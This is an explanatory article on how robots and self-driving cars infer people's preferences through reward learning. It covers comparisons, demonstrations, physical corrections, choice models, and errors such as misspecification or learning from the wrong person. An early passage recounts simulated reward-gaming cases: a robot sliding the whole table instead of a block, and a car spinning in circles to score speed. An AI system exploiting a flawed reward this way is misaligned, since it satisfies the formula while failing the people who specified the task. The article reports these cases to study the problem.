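# How robots learn people's preferences, and how learned preferences can misrepresent them

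## How robots learn what people want

Reward learning is the branch of robotics in which software uses what people say and do to estimate how they want a robot to behave. It matters for tasks that people may want done differently. A household robot clearing plates from a kitchen table can move quickly or slowly, and pass close to a glass or keep well away from it. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) use this example and point out that the right behaviour often varies between users. In his Stanford thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) applies reward learning to simulated cars, home robots and lower-body exoskeletons (powered braces that move the wearer's legs).

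A trajectory is one complete piece of robot behaviour, such as one way of handing over a cup. A reward function is a formula that gives every trajectory a number, with higher numbers for trajectories that are better for the person. Planning software can then search for the trajectory that scores highest, but getting the formula right is harder.

### The trouble with writing the formula by hand

The obvious way to get a reward function is for an engineer to write it. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) recounts two simulations in which this went wrong. A robot that was supposed to slide a block along a table learned to slide the whole table. A car rewarded for high speed on a highway learned to spin rapidly in circles instead of driving down the road. In each case, the behaviour scored well because the reward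 function left out something its author took for granted.

An engineer who writes a formula to describe other people's preferences must first find out what they are, then write a separate formula for each user. Few users could write their own. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat even a hand-written formula as only one piece of evidence about what its author really wanted, and they look for other evidence to use with it.

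### Four kinds of evidence

In a comparison, the robot shows a person two trajectories and she picks the one she prefers. Inferring what a person wants from such choices is called preference-based learning. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, cite experiments in which people found comparing two things easier than scoring one, and gave less variable answers when comparing. But each comparison gives the robot little information. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, describe a choice between a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down. The answer provides at most one bit, the information in a single yes or no.

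In a demonstration, the person performs the task herself, which gives the robot more information than a comparison does. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where a robot must get past a rug to reach a goal. If both paths in a comparison end at the goal, the robot can learn from the person's choice that she wants it off the rug, but not that she cares about the goal. If she steers the robot around the rug to the goal, her demonstration shows both, because she could have steered it somewhere else.

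People can demonstrate only what they can perform. To demonstrate a task on a robot arm, they usually have to steer it by remote control, and many control devices offer fewer directions of movement than the arm has. Palan and colleagues add that even a good demonstration may mislead, since people do not always want a machine to act as they do. They therefore use a demonstration to narrow the range of plausible reward functions, then refine the estimate with comparisons. Fifteen people each used this method to train a Fetch robot, a mobile base with a seven-jointed arm, on a reaching task in about 30 minutes. They rated the robot's behaviour as closer to what they wanted than that of a robot trained with demonstrations alone, and they preferred the combined method for training. Bıyık, who reports the same study in his thesis, found no evidence that people considered the combined method easier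 to use.

Physical corrections are pushes and pulls on a moving robot. Conventional controllers treat a push as a disturbance, so the robot yields safely and returns to what it was doing when the person lets go. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) observe that people often push on purpose because the robot is doing the task wrongly, so they use the push as evidence about the reward function. A push can also change more than the person intended. Someone who presses a passing arm down towards the table may care only about its height, but the same push may change its distance from her body, and the software should not infer that she wanted that too. Losey and colleagues therefore include a step to reduce such unintended learning. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the idea to several pushes in a row, which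 the software interprets together.

Instructions are the easiest input for most people to give, but they tend to leave out how a task should be done. According to *TacStyle* (2026), most research on language for robots covers what the robot should do, such as picking up a bottle, and only a few papers use language to adapt the robot to a person. *PARAssist* (2026) lists some that do. In one, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) read a few written examples of a user's preferences and inferred general rules for tidying a household. Another system asked the user clarifying questions. *PARAssist* also lists a robot that took no instructions and instead watched how a person did her share of making a pizza.

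### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

A robot can also change its behaviour for a user without inferring anything about her. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) distinguish three terms by who starts the change, how it happens and how far it reaches.

Customisation means that the user changes the robot's settings herself. She might pick its voice or set how often it sends notifications, and each setting stays the same until she changes it. She knows what she chose, but she needs the time and confidence to use the menus.

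Adaptation is a change a robot makes in response to its surroundings, such as turning to face whoever is speaking. It does not require a model of any particular person. It often relies on data from a whole population, and therefore on assumptions about an average user.

In personalisation, a robot adapts its behaviour to one person using a lasting model of that person. Its software builds and revises the model, often without the person's explicit input. For example, a tutoring robot might fit its feedback to a child's pace of learning, and an assistive robot might time its reminders to an older adult's daily routine.

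Andriella and colleagues describe these as regions on a continuum rather than strict categories, and one robot may do all three in a single interaction. The terms are still useful for locating errors. A user can find a setting they dislike, but may never see a mistaken inference in a user model. The definition of personalisation is also demanding, because a lasting model needs repeated contact. Andriella and colleagues report that most studies of human-robot interaction involve brief encounters on a narrow task. Such studies can test whether the software infers a preference correctly on the day, but not whether the model stays accurate as the person changes.

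### The choice model

The usual reward function is a weighted sum. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as its speed or its distance from the person. The engineer picks the features, and the software has to learn the weights, which express how much this person cares about each:

R = w₁ × (feature 1) + w₂ × (feature 2) + …

Suppose a robot can hand a cup to a user in two ways. Trajectory A keeps the arm well away from the user and moves slowly, so it scores 2 for distance and 1 for speed. Trajectory B comes closer and moves faster, so it scores 1 for distance and 2 for speed. If the user cares only about distance (weight 1 for distance, 0 for speed), A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1.

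If people always picked the higher reward, that user would always choose A. People are less reliable than that, so the model gives a probability instead:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Bewley and colleagues credit the formula to Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. The rationality parameter β says how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. When the two rewards are equal, the formula gives 50% whatever β is. When A is better by 1, it gives 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. At β = 0 the person is tossing a coin, and as β grows very large she never picks the lower reward. (Some papers, Bewley and colleagues' among them, print β for the inverse quantity, so that a high value there means an erratic person.)

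Jeon and colleagues offer a justification for this curve. If a person settles, on average, for an option within some margin of the best one, the formula gives the distribution of choices that requires the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward difference, so a person with mild preferences who answers carefully can produce the same pattern of choices as a person with strong preferences who answers carelessly. Repeating the comparison between the same two trajectories won't distinguish them. Researchers avoid this problem by fixing part of the scale in advance. Palan and colleagues limit the overall size of the weights, and the main formula in *Asking Easy Questions* omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

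### Two hypotheses about one user

The robot uses the formula to infer a person's weights from their choices. Suppose its software starts with two hypotheses about a new user, "values distance" and "values speed", each with a probability of 50%. Each hypothesis puts all the weight on the feature it names. For the cup trajectories above, the two hypotheses predict opposite choices, and under each the rewards differ by 1. Let β be 1.

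The user picks A, the distant one. That choice had a probability of 73% under "values distance" and 27% under "values speed". Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief given new evidence, multiplies each starting belief by the probability of the choice under it, so 0.5 × 0.73 gives 0.365 and 0.5 × 0.27 gives 0.135. Dividing each by their total makes them add up to 1, and "values distance" now has a probability of 73%. A second answer for distance raises that to 88%, and a third to 95%. If the second answer had been for speed instead, the probability would have returned to 50%.

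Three matching answers are convincing evidence under the model. But the model also implies that a user who values distance will pick the fast trajectory 27% of the time, so there is about an 18% chance that at least two of her three answers will point the wrong way. The choice of β matters just as much. Software that assumes β = 3 assigns a probability of 95% to a hypothesis after one answer, even if the user's real β is 1 and such an answer is right only 73% of the time. If β is set to infinity, a single mistaken answer permanently rules out the true hypothesis.

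A worse problem arises when neither hypothesis is true. Suppose the user cares equally about distance and speed. The two trajectories are then equally good to her and she picks at random, so her three answers have a one in four chance of agreeing. If they agree, the software will assign 95% probability to a preference she does not have. This is called misspecification, which means that no setting of the robot's model matches what the person wants or how she chooses. It also includes features missing from the formula and errors in the model of how people judge what they see.

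### One formula for all four inputs

Jeon and colleagues showed that the same formula also works for demonstrations, corrections and instructions. The software treats each as a choice from a set of options, and it needs a rule that turns every option into trajectories, because only trajectories have rewards.

| Input | Options in the model | How an option becomes a trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | It already is one |
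| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | It already is one |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given at that moment | The software bends the planned path smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Instruction | Every sentence the person could have used | The sentence stands for all trajectories that fit it, each equally likely |

The scheme also applies to behaviour that nobody meant as feedback. For example, a person who hits a robot's off switch could have done nothing instead. Her action therefore amounts to a comparison in which she chose a trajectory in which the robot stops where it is over the one it was about to complete.

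In a comparison, the engineer knows the person's options because they are shown on the screen. For the other three rows of the table, the engineer has to guess the options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess leads to a wrong reward function. For example, a user's joystick may be unable to move the robot arm quickly. If the model includes fast trajectories among her options anyway, it treats her slow demonstration as evidence that she likes slowness.

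### Choosing the next question

Each comparison carries so little information that the robot should choose its questions carefully. In active learning, the software picks the question from which it expects to learn most. An older method, called volume removal, looks for questions that split the remaining hypotheses as evenly as possible. *Asking Easy Questions* describes a problem with this method, using the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If the robot starts with a range from 0 to 10 metres per second, it will offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. The answer would halve the range, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık, Palan and their colleagues also proved that, by the standard of volume removal, a question that shows the same trajectory twice scores at least as well as any other.

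Their alternative scores a question by subtracting one uncertainty from another:

information gain = (how unpredictable the answer is to the robot) − (how unsure the person would be, given her own preferences)

A good question has an answer that the software cannot predict but the person can give easily. In the cup example, while the two hypotheses stand at 50% each, the software's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, the maximum. With a reward difference of 1, the person's own uncertainty is 0.84 bits, so the question provides only 0.16 bits of information. With a reward difference of 3, her uncertainty would be 0.28 bits and the question would provide 0.72. A question about two identical trajectories would provide no information.

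The software repeats this calculation after every answer. It plans only one question ahead, because finding the best full sequence would take too much computation. It can also weigh each question's value against the user's time and stop when no remaining question is worth asking. Letting people answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers in simulations.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the method with 15 people on two simulations, a car and a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each one. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulations they also preferred the resulting behaviour. The design makes the model look slightly better than it otherwise would, because participants first ranked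 the features in plain words to encourage consistent answers, and people at home would not get this preparation.

Active learning also inherits any flaws in the model that picks the questions. In a mini-golf study in Bıyık's thesis, users gave eight targets different scores, and a robot tried to learn them from comparisons between shots. The best shot under a weighted-sum reward always lay near a corner of the area the robot could reach, so the robot with that reward explored only the edges. People could not choose shots the robot never showed them, which helped hide the model's error. A more flexible reward function, with the same 15 questions, predicted people's choices significantly better.

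### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences also applies to robots. A stated preference is what a person says she wants in an interview, a questionnaire or an instruction. A revealed preference is what her choices or behaviour are taken to show that she wants. Bewley and colleagues class demonstrations, corrections and rankings as revealed preferences. Comparisons belong there too, even though the person is answering a question, because she says only which trajectory she likes better and the software infers weights she never mentioned.

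Neither what people say nor what they do should be treated as their real preference or dismissed as noise. A sincere statement can still leave out most of what matters. Someone who tells a robot to be careful has not said whether she wants it to move more slowly or stay further away. She may also be describing a robot she has never used, or saying what a relative in the room would like to hear.

Behaviour is also an incomplete guide to what people want, since it depends on what the person could do, what she could see and which options she had. Bıyık's thesis gives two examples from real users. In the driving simulation, one user preferred colliding with another car to leaving the road. Another mistook some collisions for near misses, which she thought acceptable for the sake of speed. Both users' choices point to a reward function that tolerates collisions, but the second user did not think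 she was choosing a collision. In the basket game, some people who favoured the far basket preferred a throw that overshot the baskets to one that landed in the near basket. Bıyık interprets this as credit for attempting the far basket, but a dislike of the near basket would produce the same answers.

What a person says she wants sometimes conflicts with what a robot infers about her. Someone then has to decide which counts for more, because the mathematics does not settle it. Andriella and colleagues point to dementia care, education and rehabilitation, where a robot may infer what serves a user's long-term well-being and put that above what she says. They argue that doing this repeatedly can shift expectations about who should decide, even when everyone means well.

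### Wrong about the person, or the wrong person

A robot that has learned a preference can fail its user in two quite different ways.

A learned preference can misrepresent the person it was learned from. All the errors described so far are of this kind: a few unlucky answers, a β that is too high, a demonstration shaped by the limits of a joystick. Andriella and colleagues describe two more. Software with almost no data on a new user may rely on assumptions about people of the same age or sex. Later, it may give most weight to behaviour that fits what it has already inferred. The second error is hard to detect from inside the system, because the software keeps predicting the user's behaviour accurately in the situations it creates, and its confidence rises.

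A robot can also correctly learn the preferences of someone other than the person it serves. Suppose the cup is for an elderly man who wants the arm kept well away from him, but his daughter sets up the robot. She wants the job done quickly, so she picks the fast trajectory in all three comparisons. The software then assigns 95% probability to "values speed". It has the right features and the right β, and she answered honestly, so it has learned her preference correctly. Asking her thirty more questions would only raise that probability.

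A robot can act on the preferences of people other than its user without anyone intending it. Andriella and colleagues note that other people involved also configure the robot, along with its main user. They also warn that a company may pass a model learned from one user on to another, or build it into the factory settings. A policy that pools many users' answers can likewise reflect their preferences rather than those of the person using the robot.

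Better questions, richer features and a way for the user to inspect and correct the model of her preferences all help when a robot has misread the person it asked. They do not help the man with the cup, because the robot learned from his daughter's choices instead of his. Somebody needs to ask him or, if he cannot answer, decide who may answer for him. Engineers commonly check a learned reward function by testing whether it predicts further choices by the same respondent, but this would not reveal the problem because the daughter's further choices would match the predictions.

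## Self-driving cars that imitate their owner's driving

The owner of a self-driving car can usually drive, so engineers can record her driving and give the car the same style. In imitation learning, software learns to reproduce the recorded driving directly. In inverse reinforcement learning, it searches for a reward function under which the recorded driving scores highly, then uses that function to plan new trips. Both methods learn from the right person, since the driver is also the future passenger, but they assume that she wants to be driven the way she drives.

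The phrase "back seat driving", which Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) mention in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, suggests that passengers want the driver to do what they would do themselves. The assumption that people want a self-driving car to drive as they do is still common. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that users of autonomous driving would expect its style to closely resemble their own habits. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores cars on how well they match a particular driver's style.

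### Drivers who came back as passengers

Basu and colleagues tested the assumption with 15 students, most of them aged 18 to 24. Each student sat at a table with a steering wheel and pedals, facing a projection screen, and practised until using the simulator felt like their everyday driving. They then drove a simulated 9.6-mile route, which took 15 to 20 minutes and included 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway and turning at traffic lights. The researchers asked the students to treat speed limits as they usually did.

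On a later day, the students rode as passengers through four test tasks. Two were lane changes around a slow car on the expressway, one of them with another car coming up fast in the next lane. The others were a left turn at a traffic light and a right turn on green. Four cars performed each task, in random order: an aggressive car, a defensive car (one that leaves more room and turns more slowly), a copy of another participant's driving, and a replay of the student's own driving. Without being told that one of the rides was their own, the students rated every ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

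In pilot runs, people recognised their own driving by the simulator's quirks, such as a stop that came too early because the brake felt tight. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the controls, smoothed out small sideways movements on the expressway and changed the scenery, but kept the same route and traffic conditions. To compare styles, they gave each one a defensiveness score by measuring features such as the gap to the car in front and the highest speed in a turn, putting them on a common scale and averaging them.

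Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Across all tasks, the preferred styles were more defensive than the students' own (p = .0121, so a difference at least this large would occur about once in 80 such studies if there were no real difference).

The students mostly believed they were choosing their own style. On each task, 80 to 93% of them gave their top rating to the ride they thought was most like their own driving. In defensiveness, the ride a student preferred had a correlation of .86 with the ride they thought was theirs, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. But the ride they thought was theirs had a correlation of only .40 with how defensively they had actually driven. Depending on the task, 46 to 67% of the students failed to identify their own ride. Random guessing among four rides would fail 75% of the time, so they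 knew something about how they drove, though not much. One student watched a replay of their own lane change and said the car had left more room than they would have.

Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. If so, "drive like me" is a risky instruction, because a car that takes it literally will copy the owner's recorded style, when the owner may well have a gentler one in mind.

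### Testing the inference

The count of nine students out of 15 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The standard choice model allows for people sometimes picking an option they like less. Suppose a student likes her own style best and picks it 80% of the time. Over four tasks, the probability that she picks another style at least once is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, which is close to the observed 60%. The tendency towards defensive rides is better evidence, because careless choices would not necessarily produce it. At the traffic-light turn, random choices would have produced the opposite tendency, since the aggressive car was further from the average student than the defensive car.

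The evidence is probably weaker than the p-value of .0121 indicates. The analysis treated about 60 preferences as independent, although they came from only 15 students, and it counted both rides when a student gave two the same top rating. Someone who likes gentle rides will tend to like them on every task, so four answers from one person provide less evidence than one answer from each of four people.

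The difference was also significant on only two of the four tasks, the lane change with a fast car approaching and the left turn at the light. On the other lane change, the average preferred ride was more aggressive than the students' own driving. Several students had left more room there than the defensive car did, so they had no more cautious reference car to choose. The study could find which of the four styles each student liked best, but not which style they would have chosen freely.

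The simulator might explain part of the result, because it did not move and the students could not feel themselves accelerate or brake. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which drivers in simulators without motion reached undesirably high speeds and accelerations. If that happened here, the recordings were more aggressive than the students' everyday driving, and some students were right not to recognise themselves. *Self-perception versus objective driving behavior* avoided this problem by recording 62 German participants in a real car.

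The correlation of .86 between preference and similarity may mean that people like a ride because it seems familiar. But the students rated both in the same interview, and most people think well of their own driving, so they may instead have assumed that the ride they liked was their own. If familiarity does make a ride pleasant, a car designer needs to know how passengers imagine their own driving. Otherwise, the designer can just ask which ride was better.

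### Steering on a rural road

Haselberger and colleagues studied steering in a much better simulator, a complete car cabin on a moving platform. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness, leaving 32. The participants steered along a five-kilometre digital copy of a real rural road while software controlled the speed. The researchers told them this drive was a chance to get to know the route, and secretly recorded the drive.

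Each participant then rode along the road in four styles, once in clear weather and once in rain. One ride replayed their own steering. The settings for the other three came from an earlier study of people driving on real rural roads. The passive car accelerated gently, cut curves only slightly and moved up to 22 centimetres away from the centre of its lane when a truck approached. The "rail" car aimed for the centre of the lane throughout. The "sportive" car cut curves and took them faster. Participants gave these average ratings out of 10:

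| Ride | Satisfaction | Comfort | Freedom from stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.34 | 8.40 | 8.62 |
| Rail | 7.94 | 7.92 | 7.79 |
| Replay of own steering | 6.96 | 7.06 | 7.05 |
| Sportive | 5.73 | 5.80 | 5.60 |

The passive car did significantly better than the replay on all three measures. At the end, only 18% of participants said they had clearly recognised their own steering, while 59% had noticed some similarities and 23% had noticed none. These results agree with those of Basu and colleagues, but this study had a larger sample and used a simulator that let people feel the car move.

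They also show that people may know little about why they like a ride. Oncoming trucks made participants less relaxed in every car except the passive one, which moved away from the trucks the most. Yet only 15% of participants clearly noticed that the cars reacted to traffic differently. Ratings taken during the ride uncovered this feature, but a questionnaire about driving preferences probably never would have, because few people could have named it.

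However, the comparison between the replay and the passive car is flawed. A recording of someone's steering contains their small mistakes as well as their style, while control software produced the other three rides. A passenger who dislikes the replay may dislike only the wobble from those mistakes, not the way she takes curves.

### Making the copy more cautious or more aggressive

Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) avoid this flaw in *MAVERIC*, a system that reproduces a person's style with control software instead of replaying a recording. It summarises a short drive as three numbers. A neural network uses those numbers and the surrounding traffic to predict what speed and following distance the person would choose and when they would change lanes. Conventional controllers then drive the car to match these predictions within safety limits.

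The researchers also trained the network to predict each person's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving from the same three numbers. This shows them how to change the numbers to make the car more aggressive or more cautious. Other habits, such as how much time the person spends in the left lane, stay roughly the same, so the car still drives much like its owner.

Schrum and colleagues trained the system on 30 people and tested it on 24 more in a moving simulator, on a two-lane highway with light traffic. Each of the 24 drove by hand, then took four self-driving rides. One ride copied their own style, one was 15 questionnaire points more aggressive, one was 15 points more cautious, and one kept the same level of aggression but changed other habits. More than 25% of participants preferred the cautious version to the copy, and more than 20% preferred the aggressive version to the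 copy.

Making every car a little gentler may not fix the copying problem for all drivers. More conscientious participants tended to rate the cautious version as more competent than the copy. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to trust the aggressive version more, which contradicts earlier findings that aggressive drivers want a calmer car. Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and with 24 people and many possible correlations, some of the links to personality may be due to chance.

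*MAVERIC* also tests the idea that people like whatever seems familiar. Participants who found a ride more similar to their own driving rated it higher for trust, intelligence and competence, but these correlations ranged from .16 to .34, far below the .86 in the earlier study. The measures differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but seeming familiar did not guarantee a good rating in *MAVERIC*.

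The system's scale of aggression depends on people's descriptions of their own driving, which are often wrong. Among the test drivers, position on the scale correlated at .92 with self-rated aggression but only .49 with average speed. Schrum and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how far to move the setting for a given person.

### Letting people set the style themselves

Shah, Weber and Luedtke (*Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 2026) had fourteen people drive on a simulated highway, then ride in an automated car and adjust its driving style on a screen in the cabin. The participants could, for example, change how close the car came to the vehicle in front before overtaking, and they felt the effect straight away. This addresses the objection that participants in earlier studies could choose only from a short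 menu.

Across the group, the automated driving was slower and smoother than the participants' own, stayed closer to the middle of the lane, and left a longer gap to the car in front. Some of these differences are weak evidence of preferences, because control software holds a lane more steadily than a person does whatever the settings. Speed and following distance are better evidence, since passengers could influence both directly. Everyone drove first and rode second, so the order may have affected their choices.

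Shah and colleagues describe the preferred automated styles as often inversely related to manual driving, which would mean that the fastest drivers chose the slowest automated driving. Their evidence is a similarity measure that was negative for most participants. But if the analysis put manual and automated driving on the same scale, the measure could also be negative if everyone chose a style more cautious than their own by a similar amount. The data support a shift towards caution better than a reversal.

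*From Manual to Automated Driving* (Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in following distance with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead. Drivers generally preferred a larger gap than they left when driving manually, although the difference depended on their personal style.

Haselberger and colleagues cite four studies in which people preferred their own driving style and two in which they did not. The studies used different roads, simulators and menus of styles, any of which could affect the result. Still, most of the evidence described here suggests that the average passenger wants the car to drive more cautiously than she does, though a substantial minority of passengers do not want this.

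A likely reason is the lack of control. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control of the car. A driver who follows closely knows that she is watching the brake lights ahead and is ready to brake. As a passenger, she has to trust the software to do the same. That trust may grow as people get used to a car, so their preferred style may change too.

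### Learning from the passenger

In terms of reward functions, copying goes wrong because it uses the weights that explain a person's driving to plan her rides. A simple correction is to treat the two as different:

weights for riding = weights for driving + shift

A recording of her driving, however long, provides evidence about the first term but not the shift, so the car has to learn the shift from her reactions as a passenger.

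One way for a car to learn how its owner likes to be driven is to let her compare rides. Suppose she normally leaves a gap of 1.5 seconds to the car in front. The car can let her try 1.5 and 2 seconds and ask which she prefers. If she picks 2, it can offer 2 and 2.5 next, and if she picks 1.5, it should try 1. It needs to offer styles both more and less cautious than her own, because she may not share the average passenger's preference for caution. She should judge the rides without knowing which one copies her driving, or she may choose it for that reason alone.

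Recorded driving can reduce the number of questions a passenger has to answer. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) starts with recordings of skilled drivers who were told to drive a test track either comfortably or quickly. Software uses these recordings to generate 243 simulated comparisons, which give the learning system a rough estimate of what people value before it asks a passenger anything. In one experiment, the passenger was also simulated, with preferences taken from another recorded driving style. Because those preferences match how someone drives, the experiment cannot test whether the method would detect a difference between how a real person drives and how they want to be driven.

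*STAGE* also learns a user's style from comparisons, but it assumes that users want the car to drive as they do. To save people time, Liu and colleagues developed rules for comparing the driving styles in pairs of recordings. Rules can rank two drives by aggressiveness, but people have to say which one they would prefer as passengers.

The car can also learn from the moments when its owner takes over. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested this with a version of cruise control that slows down for curves and speed limits. The driver still steers, but she shows what she dislikes about the automated speed when she presses a pedal.

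Their software adjusts the driver's pedal corrections before learning from them. People react late, so it applies the correction to a stretch of road before the point where she pressed the pedal, going back at most three seconds. People also overreact, so it averages her speed with the planned speed. If the planned speed was 70 km/h and she pushed it to 80, the car will drive at about 75 next time. If she pushes it to 80 again, the car will then drive at 77.5. This continues until she stops intervening. When she changes the set speed with the lever instead, the software uses her new speed without averaging.

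Forty-three regular users of driver assistance tried the system on a simulated rural road. Participants spent 55% of the driving time correcting the original version and 23% correcting the version that had learned from those corrections. Average satisfaction with the speed rose from 3.06 to 4.14 out of 5, and 40 of the 43 gave the learning version a higher score. But everyone used the original version first, because the learning version needed their corrections, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also told participants that the systems would adjust to their preferences, which may have encouraged favourable ratings.

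The software treated every press of a pedal, even an accidental one, as a preference, and participants found it irritating to undo what it had wrongly learned. Some were also confused when an earlier correction made the car drive faster or slower than the speed on the display. Several preferred the original system overall for this reason, even though they liked the new speeds better. Schwager and colleagues recommend that a finished product explain what it has learned and learn only from corrections that a driver makes consistently over several trips.

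Learning from corrections also makes it easier to adapt the car to particular places. In earlier research on real roads, Schwager's group found that drivers intervened consistently in a few specific curves on their commute but not in similar ones. Basu and colleagues found that the difference between the driving style people preferred and their own depended on the task. A single aggressiveness setting would miss these differences. *Drive My Way* (2026) accommodates temporary changes by combining a long-term model of a user's preferences with their current instructions, so someone who usually likes a brisk ride can ask for a conservative one.

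### What demonstrations are still good for

Recordings of human driving can still be useful. *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* compared two human-like styles with a less human-like controller based on machine learning. Participants found both human-like styles more comfortable and natural than the controller, and the defensive one the more comfortable of the two. People may therefore want a car to drive like a careful person, even if they don't want it to drive like them. The passive car on the rural road fits this description because its settings came from the gentler end of real human driving.

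A recording of the passenger's own driving also shows how she combines speed, following distance and lane changes, and how she adjusts them to conditions, without anyone having to ask her. In the steering study, participants were slightly more relaxed with the replay of their own driving in rain than in clear weather, perhaps because they had driven more carefully then. The difference was not statistically significant, but it illustrates how a recording can include an adjustment that nobody thought to ask about.

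Imitating the owner's driving can also improve on a car that drives the same way for everyone. In *Driving Like Yourself*, 50 people compared a personalised system with a baseline on two routes, and 76% preferred the personalised system on one route and 72% on the other. The study did not test a more cautious version of the personalised style, which those passengers might have liked even better. The more cautious car would score lower on a benchmark that measures only how closely a car matches its driver's own style.

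## Robot arms that lack a concept for what the person cares about

A car that copies its owner's driving may have the right features but the wrong weights, which better questions can correct. A household robot arm has a more basic problem if its list of features leaves out the one its user cares about. No set of weights can then represent her preferences correctly, and the software fits her answers using the features it does have.

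### Three answers about a laptop

The arm that hands over a cup represents two features, distance from the user and speed. Suppose its user has an open laptop on her desk. She doesn't mind how close the arm comes or how fast it moves, but she doesn't want a full cup above the laptop. Trajectory A, the slow and distant one, goes around the laptop, and trajectory B passes over it. If avoiding the laptop is worth 3 points of reward to her and her β is 1, she will pick A 95% of the time, and the chance that she picks it three times in a row is 86%.

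The software still has only two hypotheses, "values distance" and "values speed". After the user chooses A three times, the probability of "values distance" rises from 50% to 95%, as it would for a user who wanted the arm kept away from her. A user with no preference between A and B would cause an error this large only by chance, but this user causes it most of the time because her answers follow a real preference that happens to coincide with distance on her desk.

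Asking more questions makes the error worse. After she has answered A ten times, the software puts the probability that she values speed below 1 in 20,000. Checking the reward function against her further choices would not reveal the error. It shows only when she moves the laptop to the far side of the desk, into the path of the wide route, and the robot takes that route and carries the cup over the keyboard.

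### Five hundred simulated teachers

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) tested this kind of failure on a Franka Emika arm with seven joints. The task had three features: the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 teachers, each with random weights for the three features. Each teacher gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons, usually picking the trajectory with the higher reward. After each input, they calculated the robot's regret, which is how much less reward its best guess would earn than the ideal trajectory for that teacher.

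One of the learners was a Bayesian method like the one Palan and colleagues tried on the Fetch robot. When it had all three features, it learned the teachers' preferences better than the method Mehta and Losey were proposing. They then removed one feature at a time, in separate trials. Averaged across these trials, the robot's behaviour got worse as the teachers answered more questions. The software treated choices that depended on the missing feature as evidence about the other two, so further answers moved the weights in the wrong direction.

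Mehta and Losey's own method does not need a list of features because a neural network, a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, scores the positions of the arm and the objects directly. To learn from a demonstration, the software makes slightly distorted copies of the trajectory and adjusts the network until the demonstration scores higher than the copies. It does the same with a physical correction, and also adjusts the network until the corrected stretch scores higher than the robot's original motion. When a person compares trajectories, it adjusts the network until the chosen one scores higher than the rejected one. Planning software then searches for a high-scoring trajectory, so the arm does not have to learn by trial and error next to a person.

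This network was given no features, yet it ended the simulation with lower regret than the Bayesian learner that was missing one feature. It learned better when the software trained several networks on the same inputs and asked for comparisons between pairs of trajectories on which those networks confidently disagreed.

When the list of features is complete, the simpler Bayesian method does at least as well as the network. It did better with the 500 teachers. In a smaller simulation, where 15 simulated people gave six inputs each, Mehta and Losey found no significant difference between their network and a Bayesian learner given all the features. They also simulated a UR10, an arm with six joints, using simulated people who gave 20 demonstrations and corrections per task. With every feature supplied, the feature-based methods matched the network at keeping the arm near the table and beat it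 at carrying a cup upright. When the only feature supplied was the robot's distance from the goal, the network did better at carrying the cup and at keeping clear of a laptop.

These simulations make a complete list of features look more attainable than it is. The simulated teachers with three features chose by a weighted sum of the engineer's features, but real people may not. The simulations also make the missing feature fairly easy for the network to find. The network receives the positions of the arm and the objects, so it can calculate the distance to a ball. It could not learn that a user dislikes the noise of the motors unless the robot recorded the noise.

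Mehta and Losey also had 15 people teach a real arm, and they rated the new method a better learner than three alternatives. But none of the four methods used features, so we can't infer from the study how real people would fare with a robot that is missing a feature. An engineer can read the weights in a two-feature formula and see what the robot will aim for, but the network's flexibility makes that much harder. Mehta and Losey acknowledge that without added limits, they cannot guarantee that the arm will learn to behave safely around people.

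### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

Another option is to keep the list of features and detect when it can't explain the person's behaviour. In the examples so far, the software assumes a fixed value for β. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues estimate β together with the reward. A low estimate means that the person's behaviour looks random in terms of the robot's features. The software treats this as a sign that none of its hypotheses fits, and learns little from the correction.

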